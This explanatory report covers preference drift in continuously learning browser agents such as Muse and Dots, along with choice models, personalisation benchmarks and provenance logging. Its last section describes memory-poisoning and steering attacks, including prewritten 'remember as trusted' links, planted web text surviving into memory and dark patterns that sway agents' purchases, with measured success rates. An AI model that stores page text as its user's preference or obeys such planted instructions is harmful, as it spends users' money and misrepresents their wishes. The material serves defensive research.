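# Preference drift in browser agents that learn continuously from a single user

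## What browser agents learn about their users, and what can go wrong

A browser agent is an AI system that reads and acts on web pages for a user. It searches, fills in forms, compares offers and buys things. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer questions and retrieve information but take no action on the user's behalf. An agent asked to "find me a room in Lisbon for Thursday" may also book it.

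Some of these agents also learn about their user from each task, which spares the user a good deal of explaining. But the agent then has to interpret each new piece of behaviour, which is hard because people's tastes change. Preference drift is change over time in what the user wants. The agent cannot observe this drift directly. It uses the user's clicks, purchases and remarks to update its preference record, which is whatever it stores about what the user wants.

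### The learning cycle

In the Lisbon request, the user asks for a hotel without mentioning price, district or breakfast. The agent fills the gaps from its preference record, which might show that this user normally pays under $100 a night. It opens a booking site, sets the price filter, goes through the results and shows the user three hotels, or books one outright if it has permission. It then sees whether the user accepts, asks for something else, cancels a day later or says nothing. Finally, the agent writes to the record or decides to leave it unchanged, and the next request starts from whatever the record now contains.

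An agent can do lasting damage when it writes an entry in the user's record. A bad answer mostly affects one conversation, but the agent will read a bad entry again before every later booking. The evidence for an entry is also less reliable than it looks. Much of it consists of implicit signals, meaning behaviour from which the agent infers a preference the user hasn't stated. In the example, the agent had also used the old record to pick the three hotels the user chose from, and choosing a $90 room from a list of $90 rooms reveals very little about the user's price preferences.

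Companies that sell such systems to employers have begun to log this cycle. Microsoft (2026) records every memory update by its office assistant, M365 Copilot, in the customer's audit logs. The company says it wants to trace what content Copilot processed, what it stored in memory, and how that memory affected later interactions. Such a log depends on provenance, a stored record of whether each entry came from the user's words, the user's actions, the agent's actions or a web page. How much trust an entry such as "prefers central hotels" deserves depends heavily on which of these it came from.

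### Notes and weights

An agent can store what it learns as written notes or a profile, which its software gives the model when a task begins. This leaves the model itself unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can retrain the model on the user's history, which changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The retrained agent behaves differently towards that user, but what it learned is not recorded as readable text.

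Errors are easier to fix when an agent stores preferences in notes than when it stores them in model weights. A user can read the note "prefers budget hotels", see that it dates from their student days and delete it. Weights contain no such entry, so the developer generally has to restore an earlier copy of the model or retrain it. One advantage of weights is that training can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, which notes therefore leave out.

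Notes also leave a lot out. In its help pages for Atlas, a web browser it has since retired, OpenAI gave an example of a note inferred from browsing: the user regularly visits two named sites to shop for specialty tea. The note summarises the behaviour fairly but omits the reason for it. The user could be a tea drinker or someone looking for a birthday present.

OpenAI's agent now draws on ChatGPT's memory. When that memory launched in April 2024, the system saved entries only during a chat, and mostly in response to a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI acknowledges that these saved memories tended to become inaccurate or less relevant over time. The Singapore entry, for example, would be out of date by August. In April 2025 the company added a process it calls "dreaming", in which the model goes through the chat history in the background and organises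 the memory automatically. Users no longer have to ask for an entry, so they may not know that one exists.

OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on. Meta (2026) likewise uses interactions with its agent to train its AI models unless the person opts out. This training changes the weights of models that serve everybody, so it bears more on privacy than on how well an agent knows one user. Meta's announcement describes no separate retraining for each user, and what OpenAI calls memory is a body of notes. The preference record in both companies' current agents is therefore best thought of as notes.

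### Muse and Dots

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user. It has its own browser and runs on a dedicated virtual machine, which also holds the user's data. Muse can act on details that the user mentioned only once, and it makes suggestions without being asked. In Meta's example, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, then into a menu for a dinner party, and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

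Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, and Meta gives them a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do. But Meta did not mention a similar list of everything Muse has concluded about a user in its announcement. Without one, users would have to suspect that Muse had drawn a conclusion before they could ask Muse to forget it.

Meta promises that Muse does not share conversations, or the data in a person's virtual machine, with its ad systems, and says that the product contains no advertising. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, calls the promise about conversations a policy rather than a property of the system, at least until Meta ships a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. That seems right, and advertising is not the only commercial interest. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans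 to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the newsletter Platformer. If the cut rises with the price, Meta earns more from an expensive hotel than from a cheap one. This is a reason to measure the agent's influence on its users, though it is not evidence that Muse steers anyone.

OpenAI's Dots followed on 29 September 2026. Each agent, called a dot, works in a browser on its own cloud machine, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Its tasks include making travel arrangements. Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026) reports that Dots were only for paying users at launch and reached the $20-a-month tier on 2 December. On the same day, OpenAI began letting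 dots sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, if the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, and advises users to check beforehand what the dot remembers and whether its work trains OpenAI's models.

According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory and then learns how the user likes to work. Any errors in that memory may therefore carry over. Users can check what ChatGPT knows about them on a summary page, which The Decoder reported is sorted into categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education. Each entry has the options "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again".

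ChatGPT's memory controls delete less than their labels suggest. According to OpenAI, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the original source in place. Deleting the whole memory and turning it off doesn't delete past chats either. ChatGPT may show the sources behind a personalised answer, such as a past chat or a connected email, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped the response. A user who checks the sources for a strange hotel suggestion may therefore not find the entry responsible.

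According to CMOtech Asia's summary, OpenAI says a good memory should carry forward useful context, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current as circumstances change. An agent can make progress on the first two by storing more and reading it more faithfully. Staying current is harder because the agent has to notice when something it stored has stopped being true, while keeping the entries that are still good.

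### Three expensive hotels

Suppose a user has booked hotels through the same agent for two years and has never paid more than $100 a night. The agent's record of the user includes the entry "prefers cheap hotels". Then, within two months, the user books three rooms at around $280 a night. What should the agent write in the record now?

The user's preference may have changed, perhaps because they got a pay rise or because a bad back has made a good mattress more important. This new preference is lasting, meaning it holds across situations and over months, so an agent that keeps filtering at $100 will hide the hotels the user now wants.

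All three bookings may also belong to one episode. For example, the user's sister is getting married in an expensive town, and the family meets there three times. The user did want those rooms, but this was a passing preference that ends with the wedding. An agent that records "now prefers upmarket hotels" will start the next holiday search with the wrong hotels, and if it has permission to buy, the mistake costs the user money.

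A booking site can also influence which room is chosen. It may list the expensive rooms first, preselect an upgrade, or show a banner about the last room at this price. People give in to these tactics without coming to like expensive hotels, and an agent choosing for them may be no more resistant. A page can also contain text meant to plant a false entry directly in the agent's record, an attack called memory poisoning. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce that risk but do not remove it.

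The agent itself may also have caused the change. Suppose the first expensive booking was a one-off, but the agent put a similar hotel at the top of its next list. The user was busy and accepted it, and the agent treated this as confirmation and did the same again. By the third booking, the agent was learning from behaviour that its own earlier choices had helped to produce, which is a feedback loop. The user's taste may or may not have changed as well. If the user would go back to $90 rooms as soon as the suggestions stopped, only the behaviour has changed. If the user has come to want the better rooms, and would not have done so without the agent, that is an induced preference shift.

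All four explanations assume that "prefers cheap hotels" was once true, but it may never have been. Perhaps the user asked for a cheap hotel for a single trip two years ago, and the agent saved the request as a general rule. Its price filter then hid everything above $100, and the user chose the best of the rooms listed, thinking there were no others. The user found the three expensive rooms by searching manually. In this case, the user's preferences have not changed, and the bookings that look like a change are the agent's first good evidence of what the user prefers.

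### Preference drift, record error and notation

The last case is record error without drift. Record error is a gap between the preference record and what the user wants, whichever of the two has changed. It often accompanies drift, when the user changes and the record lags behind, but either can occur alone. If a user announces a change and the agent promptly records it, there is drift but no record error. An agent can also create an error by updating the record, for example by turning the wedding bookings into a general rule when the user's preferences haven't changed. These situations look much alike to the agent, since in each the user made a different choice from the one the record predicted.

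Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let t count turns of the learning cycle.

- θ_t is the user state: what the user wants at turn t, taken as a pattern across situations. The agent never observes it.
- m_t is the preference record.
- c_t is the context, such as the purpose of a trip, the company and who is paying. The agent usually sees only part of it.
- w_t is the page content: listings, their order, prices, banners and any hidden text.
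- a_t is the agent's action, which includes what it searches for, shows, suggests, buys or asks.

The agent chooses a_t from m_t, w_t and as much of c_t as it can see. The user's behaviour then depends on θ_t, c_t, w_t and a_t. The agent uses that behaviour, and what it saw along the way, to update m_t to m_{t+1}. Meanwhile θ_t becomes θ_{t+1}, mostly for reasons outside the browser, though w_t and a_t may contribute. Preference drift is a change in θ_t. A file of notes can't be compared directly with a state of mind, so we define record error in terms of choices. The record m_t is in error if there are contexts in which it predicts a different choice from the one θ_t favours.

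| Cause of the three bookings | What moved | What belongs in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | θ_t | A new entry in place of the old one |
| Passing need | c_t | Nothing, or a note that expires with the occasion |
| Pressure from a page | w_t | Nothing about the user's taste |
| The agent's own suggestions | a_t, and perhaps θ_t afterwards | The bookings, marked as following a suggestion |
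| Record wrong from the start | Nothing about the user; m_t was already in error | A correction, and less trust in entries that rest on the old one |

The boundary between θ_t and c_t is partly a convention. A wedding is plainly context, but a new job with a generous travel budget may last ten years, and it makes little difference to a booking agent whether that counts as a change of circumstances or of taste. The causes can also overlap. A user may book the first expensive room for the wedding and the second because a banner said it was the last one, then discover on the third night that sleeping well is worth $280 to them.

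## Reading preferences from browsing behaviour

To choose among the five explanations of the three hotel bookings, an agent must first estimate how much a single booking reveals about the user's preferences. The standard approach combines a model of how people choose with a rule for inferring their preferences from their choices.

### One booking as evidence

The usual choice model is the logit model, which robotics researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use it to study how robots infer goals from what people do. Let C be the set of options a person chooses from, and v_θ(i) the value of option i to someone with preferences θ. The probability of choosing i is then

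P(i | θ, C) = exp(β·v_θ(i)) / Σ_{j∈C} exp(β·v_θ(j))

The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at a high β they almost always pick the best one. The model allows for mistakes, so one odd booking doesn't rule out any preference.

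Bayes' rule then turns the choice into evidence:

P(θ | i, C) ∝ P(i | θ, C) · P(θ)

The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ, multiplies each one by the probability that a user with that θ would make the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a site offers two hotels, a cheap one on the outskirts and a more expensive one by the station. A price-first user picks the cheap hotel 90% of the time, and a location-first user picks it 30% of the time. (With β = 1, the price-first user values the cheap hotel about 2.2 units above the other, and the location-first user about 0.85 units below it.) The agent starts by treating the two types of user as equally likely. If the user picks the cheap hotel, the probability that they are price-first rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

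Choosing the more expensive hotel would have been more informative. Price-first users pick it 10% of the time and location-first users 70%, so the probability that the user is price-first would have dropped to 12.5%.

If the cheap hotel were next to the station, both kinds of user would pick it 90% of the time, so the probability of each kind would stay at 50% however often the user booked it. An agent that simply counted cheap bookings would grow more confident with each one that the user prefers cheap hotels.

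Counting bookings is also misleading when they aren't independent. Three cheap picks on unrelated trips each triple the odds, taking them from even to 27 to 1. But three bookings for the same wedding may share a cause, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

### What the log has to hold

All of these calculations depend on C, which is missing from a record containing only "booked the $90 room". In the Lisbon example, the agent's own price filter had removed the more expensive rooms. The log must therefore include the options on the list, their prices and locations, and any filter the agent applied.

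Even a complete list of options may include some the user never noticed. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The same error occurs with the two hotels if the cheap one is far down the page and the user never scrolls to it. The agent lowers the probability that the user puts price first from 50% to 12.5%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

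Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of wrong assumptions about a person's options in small simulated worlds, where a robot had to learn how much the person minded crossing lava. Typically, a wrong assumption made no difference to the robot's later plan, but the average result was worse because a few cases went very badly. The most harmful mistake was to believe that the person had turned down an excellent option they never had, while missing some options they did have. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes a similar error, in which a robot watches an inexperienced user tip a cup, assumes they could have held it level, and infers that they wanted to spill it. The paper's remedy is to err towards underestimating what the person could have done. A browser agent could do likewise by treating a hotel as unseen unless there is some sign that the user looked at it.

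The order of the list is one such sign. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, studied how the rankings on sites such as Amazon and Expedia affect shoppers. This is hard to measure, because a site tends to rank highly what people would have liked anyway. According to INFORMS's *Do we really buy those ‘Top-Rated’ deals when we shop online?* (2018), a summary of the study, a high position causes people to look at a product but does not necessarily affect the purchase decision directly. In the terms of the model, position mostly changes C and leaves v_θ alone. An agent that logs positions can at least guess which hotels the user considered. (Position effects can also build up over time, once an agent learns from them.)

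The log also has to record whether the user or the agent took each action. If the agent picked the hotel, it relied on the old record and the page, and would have made the same choice whatever the user now wants. That choice is therefore not evidence about θ, though the user's reaction to it may be. The agent's choices also reflect its own biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects in AI shopping agents' choices, which differed between models. The agents responded to price, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, but by very different amounts. Their behaviour also shifted when a provider upgraded its model. If an agent learned from its own purchases, an upgrade could therefore look like a change in the user's taste, so it is worth logging the model version too.

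*Behind the Prompt* (2026) gives some idea of the effect of ignoring the difference. The study replaced half of a click model's training data with the activity of agents it classes as "low-validation". The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks relevant items above irrelevant ones, fell by 8.5%. The data cover 12 days on a single platform, and the loss for one user's record could be larger or smaller. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) calls for decision traces that hold the recommendations, the agent's intermediate reasoning and its actions. The log described here is similar but lacks the reasoning, which helps someone work out why the agent set a filter.

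### How well agents do it

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether web agents can infer preferences from a browsing history. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026), published in September, is the harder one. It has 480 tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a map site. Each task leaves out something the agent needs to know. For example, a user asks how long it takes to get from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building, and the right answer is the driving time because this user prefers to drive.

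Shin and colleagues created the histories by inventing ten users, each with twelve preferences in areas such as transport, diet, brands and how they sort products. A language model then browsed as each user, following instructions that stated the preference outright ("I prefer driving"). The test agent sees the resulting screenshots without the instructions. Its software looks up the two past sessions that best match the new task, has a small model infer a preference from them, and adds that preference to the agent's prompt. Half of the tasks depend on one preference and half on two.

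The success rates below are ranges over six models.

| What the agent has to go on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 7.29–9.17% |
| A preference inferred from two past sessions | 10.42–15.62% |
| A profile that GPT-5 wrote from all the sessions, including the browsing model's own reasoning | 14.17–17.71% |
| All twelve true preferences | 25.21–68.33% |
| Only the true preferences the task needs | 40.83–82.92% |

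The best model completed 15.62% of tasks when it had to infer the user's preference and 82.92% when it was given the preference. The small gain over having no history seems to come from the user's own behaviour, because when Shin and colleagues swapped in the history of a user with opposite tastes, its completion rate fell to 7.50%.

Two people with no connection to the project looked at 60 of the sessions, without the instructions, and named the right preference 85.83% of the time on average, so the sessions usually contained enough information to identify it. This figure is not directly comparable with the agent's 15.62%, because the human readers were given the session and only had to name the preference, while the agent had to find the session, read it and then complete a new task on a website.

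Shin and colleagues separated these steps. The search found the right session 71.88% of the time. A language model then judged whether the agent's behaviour fitted the user's preference. Gemini-3-Pro, the most successful of the six models, met this test in 27.71% of tasks. Most of the loss therefore comes between finding the session and acting on it, when the agent has to infer the user's preference from the session. A common mistake was to take a user who filters products for one who sorts them.

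Gemini-3-Pro also often failed at execution, completing only 47.37% of the tasks in which it acted on the right preference. It usually failed by not stopping when it should have, getting stuck in loops, or trying clicks that didn't work. Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors, which have little to do with knowing the user. An agent that learns should change its record of the user's preferences when they reject a hotel because it misread their taste, but not when it knew their taste and clicked the wrong button, because that would add an error to a correct entry.

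An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a task it completes. Gemini-3-Pro completed 75 tasks, but the percentages imply that its behaviour did not fit the user's preference in 12 of them, where it may have succeeded by luck. An agent that took every completed task as confirmation of its record of the user's preferences would be wrong about those 12.

The last two rows of the table show another difficulty. The best model did almost 15 points worse when given all twelve preferences than when given only the relevant ones. In one case, an agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's liking for European cheese, but then also applied an irrelevant sorting habit and returned the wrong product. Hu, Ge and colleagues, in *Orion*, describe the opposite mistake of averaging everything into one profile. For example, if a user buys cheap household goods and expensive electronics,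 the averaged profile becomes "likes good value", and the agent looks for a cheap camera. Their agent, Orion, keeps a general profile and a small separate one for each kind of product, and retrieves the one that fits the request. Hu and colleagues report accuracy 17.2% to 20.0% above the strongest alternatives. An agent likewise needs separate profiles for a traveller who books cheap rooms when alone and good ones when with their parents.

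### Repetition and stable tastes

*PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,524 queries for 200 invented users on 317 live websites. Some queries refer to a single past visit, such as "the recipe I looked at last Tuesday", while others depend on a habit, such as "a book in the genre I usually enjoy". To build each habit into a user's browsing history, a browsing model visited the site five to eight times with the same preference and a different target each time.

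Yang and colleagues' own memory system stores notes about individual sessions and about patterns across them. On habit queries that involved a single site, agents with this memory succeeded in 21.60% to 62.73% of cases, depending on the model. On queries that involved two or three sites, the best success rate was 26.37%. Without any history, the agents almost never succeeded, though they often reached a page that satisfied the request as stated. GPT-5.4-mini did so 79.81% of the time, but applied the user's preference only 7.73% of the time.

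These scores are much higher than AdaptArena's, and the benchmarks' designs explain a good part of the difference. PersonaTrail repeats each preference several times, while AdaptArena has one session for each. PersonaTrail's requests also include phrases like "the genre I usually enjoy", which show the agent that there is a preference to look for and what it is about. A real user who types "find me a room in Lisbon" gives no such hint.

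Repetition alone is not enough to identify a preference. Yang and colleagues tested a simple rule that takes the user's most frequent click as their preference, and it was right on 6.9% of single-site queries. The most frequent clicks were on search buttons, cookie banners and menus. The rule's accuracy rose to 41.4% when it was given only the relevant sessions, and to 86.0% when it was also given the type of preference to look for. A language model with neither kind of help was right 61.9% of the time. These results suggest that most of the difficulty is in deciding which actions reflect a preference.

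When Yang and colleagues removed the notes about patterns, Gemini-3-Flash's success on habit queries fell by 7.75 points. It fell by 8.78 points when they removed the notes about individual sessions instead. A summary such as "prefers mystery novels" evidently doesn't replace the records of the visits behind it, and an agent that discards those records also can't check the summary later.

Both benchmarks assume that preferences are stable. In PersonaTrail, the first value a user gets for a preference on a site applies to the whole history, so a user who starts with mysteries keeps reading mysteries. AdaptArena treats preferences as relatively stable and does not test ones that change or depend on the situation. This makes the tests fair, since each query has one right answer, but an agent could score 100% on both and still mishandle the three expensive hotels. Yang and colleagues suggest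 changing a user's preference halfway through the history, which their software could do, but they leave it to future work.

### When people don't endorse what they do

People sometimes choose things they don't want, which the discussion so far has treated as noise. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

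Their model splits the user in two. "System 2" is forward-looking, and Kleinberg and colleagues count its preferences as the real ones. "System 1" is impulsive and simply reacts to the item in front of it. The user goes through a feed of items, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as it is interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in that time.
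- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

If the user visits at all, the expected benefit to system 2 and the expected length of the session are

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user views five items on average and gains 5. The site then changes its content, and sessions grow to an average of eight items. If the new content holds system 2's interest for longer (q = 0.875), the gain rises to 8. If it is only harder to put down (p = 0.75), the gain falls to 2. Session length can't distinguish the two cases because it is the same in both. If the site pushes p above 5/6, the user expects to lose by visiting and stops coming, even though sessions are longest just before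 that point.

A browser agent has reason to be careful about inferring preferences from time spent and clicks. A user may open forty listings for seaside villas at midnight without wanting a villa, or without wanting to have spent the evening that way. If a user has decided to stop buying crisps, handing the shopping to an agent could help, since the agent can act on that decision without the user having to see the crisps. But an agent that learned from the user's old browsing may go on buying them.

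The model rests on the contested assumption that the reflective self is the one that counts. Someone might reasonably say that they also wanted the impulsive hotel upgrade, and enjoyed it. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every temptation as harmful. In one of their examples, content that is harder to put down is also more enjoyable, and the best level of p is above zero.

Evidence from Twitter suggests that the gap exists outside the model. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent. The researchers asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like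 each one. Overall, users rated the algorithm's picks 0.06 standard deviations higher, but among political tweets they rated its picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. These modest effects suggest that engagement is a passable guide to what people want on most subjects, but a poor one where the content makes them angry.

Which act the agent observes also matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared users' stated values with the values in posts they engaged with on X. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for replies was close to zero, and slightly negative among Democrats, possibly because people reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, so this estimate is rough. Still, the distinction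 carries over easily to shopping. Saving a hotel to a shortlist is a better sign of liking it than opening its page, which the user may have done out of curiosity about the price.

### What people say can be wrong too

An alternative is to ignore behaviour and rely on what users say, though economists have traditionally preferred to rely on behaviour. Milli and colleagues note that stated preferences may fail to predict what people do, and that people may shape their answers to suit whoever is asking. People also get tired of answering, and the researchers could not rule out that fatigue affected their own survey, which asked about some twenty tweets in a row.

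Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. On reflection, people had asked for a feed that agreed with them. Whether that is an error depends on what the feed is for, but it shows that reflection doesn't remove bias.

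A user booking a hotel may say that location doesn't matter and then turn down every room more than ten minutes from the station. The user means it, but may never have had to think about location because the hotels they could afford were always central.

The choice model can use statements as well as behaviour, because a statement is also something the user does. The agent can estimate how likely each kind of user would be to say it, given the question and who was listening. "Keep it cheap" from someone booking on their employer's account is weaker evidence of thrift than the same words about their own holiday. Survey answers are too scarce to guide every decision, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform can use them to check whether more engagement goes with more satisfaction, and so decide how far to trust the behaviour. An agent could make the same check with a few of the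 user's remarks after a trip. If the user was glad of the $280 rooms, the later bookings deserve more weight. If they were unhappy with the bill each time, the agent should record both the bookings and the unhappiness rather than average them into a preference for $180 hotels.

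## Keeping web pages from changing the preference record

A web page can distort the preference record in three ways. The agent may store text from the page as if the user had said it. The page may steer the agent's choice, which is then recorded as the user's preference. Or the page may pressure the user into a purchase they would not otherwise have made.

An agent can't protect itself by refusing every surprising entry, because real preference drift is surprising too. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) describes outdated memory and poisoned memory as problems that call for opposite decisions. The agent should overwrite an old address if the user has moved, but keep it if a web page planted the new one. Training a model to manage memory made it more accurate and lowered the success rate of attacks. Still, the wording of an entry often reveals little about whether it is genuine, and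 most of the defences below depend on knowing where the entry came from.

### Page text stored as the user's words

Memory poisoning requires only one successful write to the agent's memory. A hidden instruction on a page normally stops working when the session ends, but it persists if the agent saves it as something like "the user prefers this site".

Businesses already try to influence which sources AI assistants remember as trustworthy. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic had found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The links sat behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and ready-made tools for adding such buttons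 are freely available. Microsoft counted only attempts. The effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and several earlier attacks on Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked.

These buttons are a problem for any system that labels entries by origin, because the user's click puts a prewritten request in the box where the user normally types. If the software labels everything in that box as the user's words, it gives an advertiser the user's authority. It would be safer to label text filled in by a link as page content.

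*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark that measures how often planted text gets into an agent's memory. It has 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack. Each case plants text in a web page, email, file or other content that the agent reads during an ordinary task. After the session, a language model checks whether the planted text is in the agent's memory. If it is, a second session with a related request tests whether the text changes what the agent does.

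The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same language model. OpenClaw stored the planted item in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the item influenced the later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% of the time in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the rest of the agent's design. Hermes saves things more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model runs a search. Saving and recalling freely also makes an agent good at personalisation, so a developer can't remove all of this exposure without losing some personalisation.

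Filters for hidden instructions help only partly. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of the attacks with telltale patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. A plausible remark about what guests prefer has no such pattern for a filter to detect. The results come from a single model, and in the web-browsing cases the agent received the page text as a labelled block instead of fetching it. The agent also had instructions to treat that block as untrusted.

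A planted item can stay in an agent's memory and affect what the agent does in later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed single items through 155 sequences of tasks, using five memory systems. Each item appeared once, in the result of one tool call. In sequences that stayed within one area, such as travel or banking, four of the systems stored some version of the item almost every time, and the fifth did so 61% of the time. Depending on the memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of sequences. The range rose to 30% to 71% when a second model adapted the planted text to each memory system.

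An agent that acted on one of these items could also write a new entry about what it had done, and later sessions would then retrieve both. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established precedent. In a preference record, the repeated entries would look like a habit of the user's.

Having harmless conversations in memory gives some protection against planted items. In sequences that mixed several areas and began with about 48 harmless conversations in memory, planted items affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. They affected none with one memory system, but with another they affected at least one later task in 45% of sequences. An agent with two years of its user's history may be harder to mislead than a new one, but it can still be misled.

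An agent can also store a true preference that belongs to somebody else. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read posts by other agents. An attacker's post quoted a conversation in which the poster's user said they preferred a particular tool. The post carried the correct source label, yet the agents that read it often recorded the preference as their own user's. On average, they then chose the attacker's tool 92% of the time.

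In the three memory systems the researchers examined closely, 76% to 99% of the stored entries assigned the preference to the wrong user and left out its source. When an entry named the right person, the attack succeeded only about 9% of the time. A provenance label must therefore record whose preference an entry describes as well as where the agent read it. A browser agent could assign a preference to the wrong person even without an attacker, since hotel reviewers often mention their own preferences, such as always asking for a quiet room.

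### Page effects on the agent's choice

A page can influence what an agent buys without planting anything in its memory. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that both position on the page and badges affect AI shopping agents' choices. The agents chose from a grid of eight products, with positions, badges, prices and ratings varied at random. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" tag lowered the rate to between 8% and 9%, depending on the model, while an "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 20% and 43%. A tag warning that only a few were left had little effect, or a slightly negative one.

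Position mattered just as much. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect. The effects also persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so better visual perception won't remove them.

Those were models from 2025, but newer ones are also easy to steer. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, tested three "decision models", a recent kind of model that picks from a set of options without writing any text, which makes it fast and cheap. The agents shopped in a simulated grocery store, choosing between two products in each of six categories. When the store preselected one product, they bought it 97.5% to 99.9% of the time. When it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction,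 they bought it 75% to 96% of the time. In a neutral store, the figure was 47% to 49%. (It was bound to be near half, because each product in a pair was the target in half of the runs.)

Models that reason before they act are not much better. Kaltenpoth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, in which more reasoning reduced the share of agents that kept the preselected product only from 92% to 86%. It raised the share that followed the satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on dark patterns, which are page designs that trick people into decisions they didn't intend. The agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average.

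Suppose a user never eats breakfast, but a booking site preselects it and the agent leaves the box ticked on five trips. If the agent builds its preference record by counting purchases, it will record that the user always takes breakfast, without having asked. On the next trip, the agent will tick the box itself, even on a site that leaves it blank.

Provenance labels handle this case well if the log marks the breakfasts as the agent's own acts. The agent may still learn something about a hotel's quality from a badge, but nothing about this user. However, the label doesn't recover the user's money. Since instructions to the model alone did so little, the developer could also protect the purchase by having the software clear optional extras and shuffle the results before the model sees them.

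### From label to rollback

Defences against planted text work best in sequence. Suppose the agent reads a travel blog and drafts the entry "prefers Aurora hotels". The software first labels the draft with its origin, based only on the channel the text came through, regardless of its wording.

The agent then has to keep the label when it summarises its notes. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways the label can be lost: the agent may paraphrase the page, so that the note looks like its own; a trusted tool may repeat text from an untrusted page; or several planted items may seem to confirm one another. In Louck's design, a note derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, however harmless its wording becomes. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which every attack succeeded when planted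 text took on the trust level of the tool that passed it along, but none did when the text kept the original page's label.

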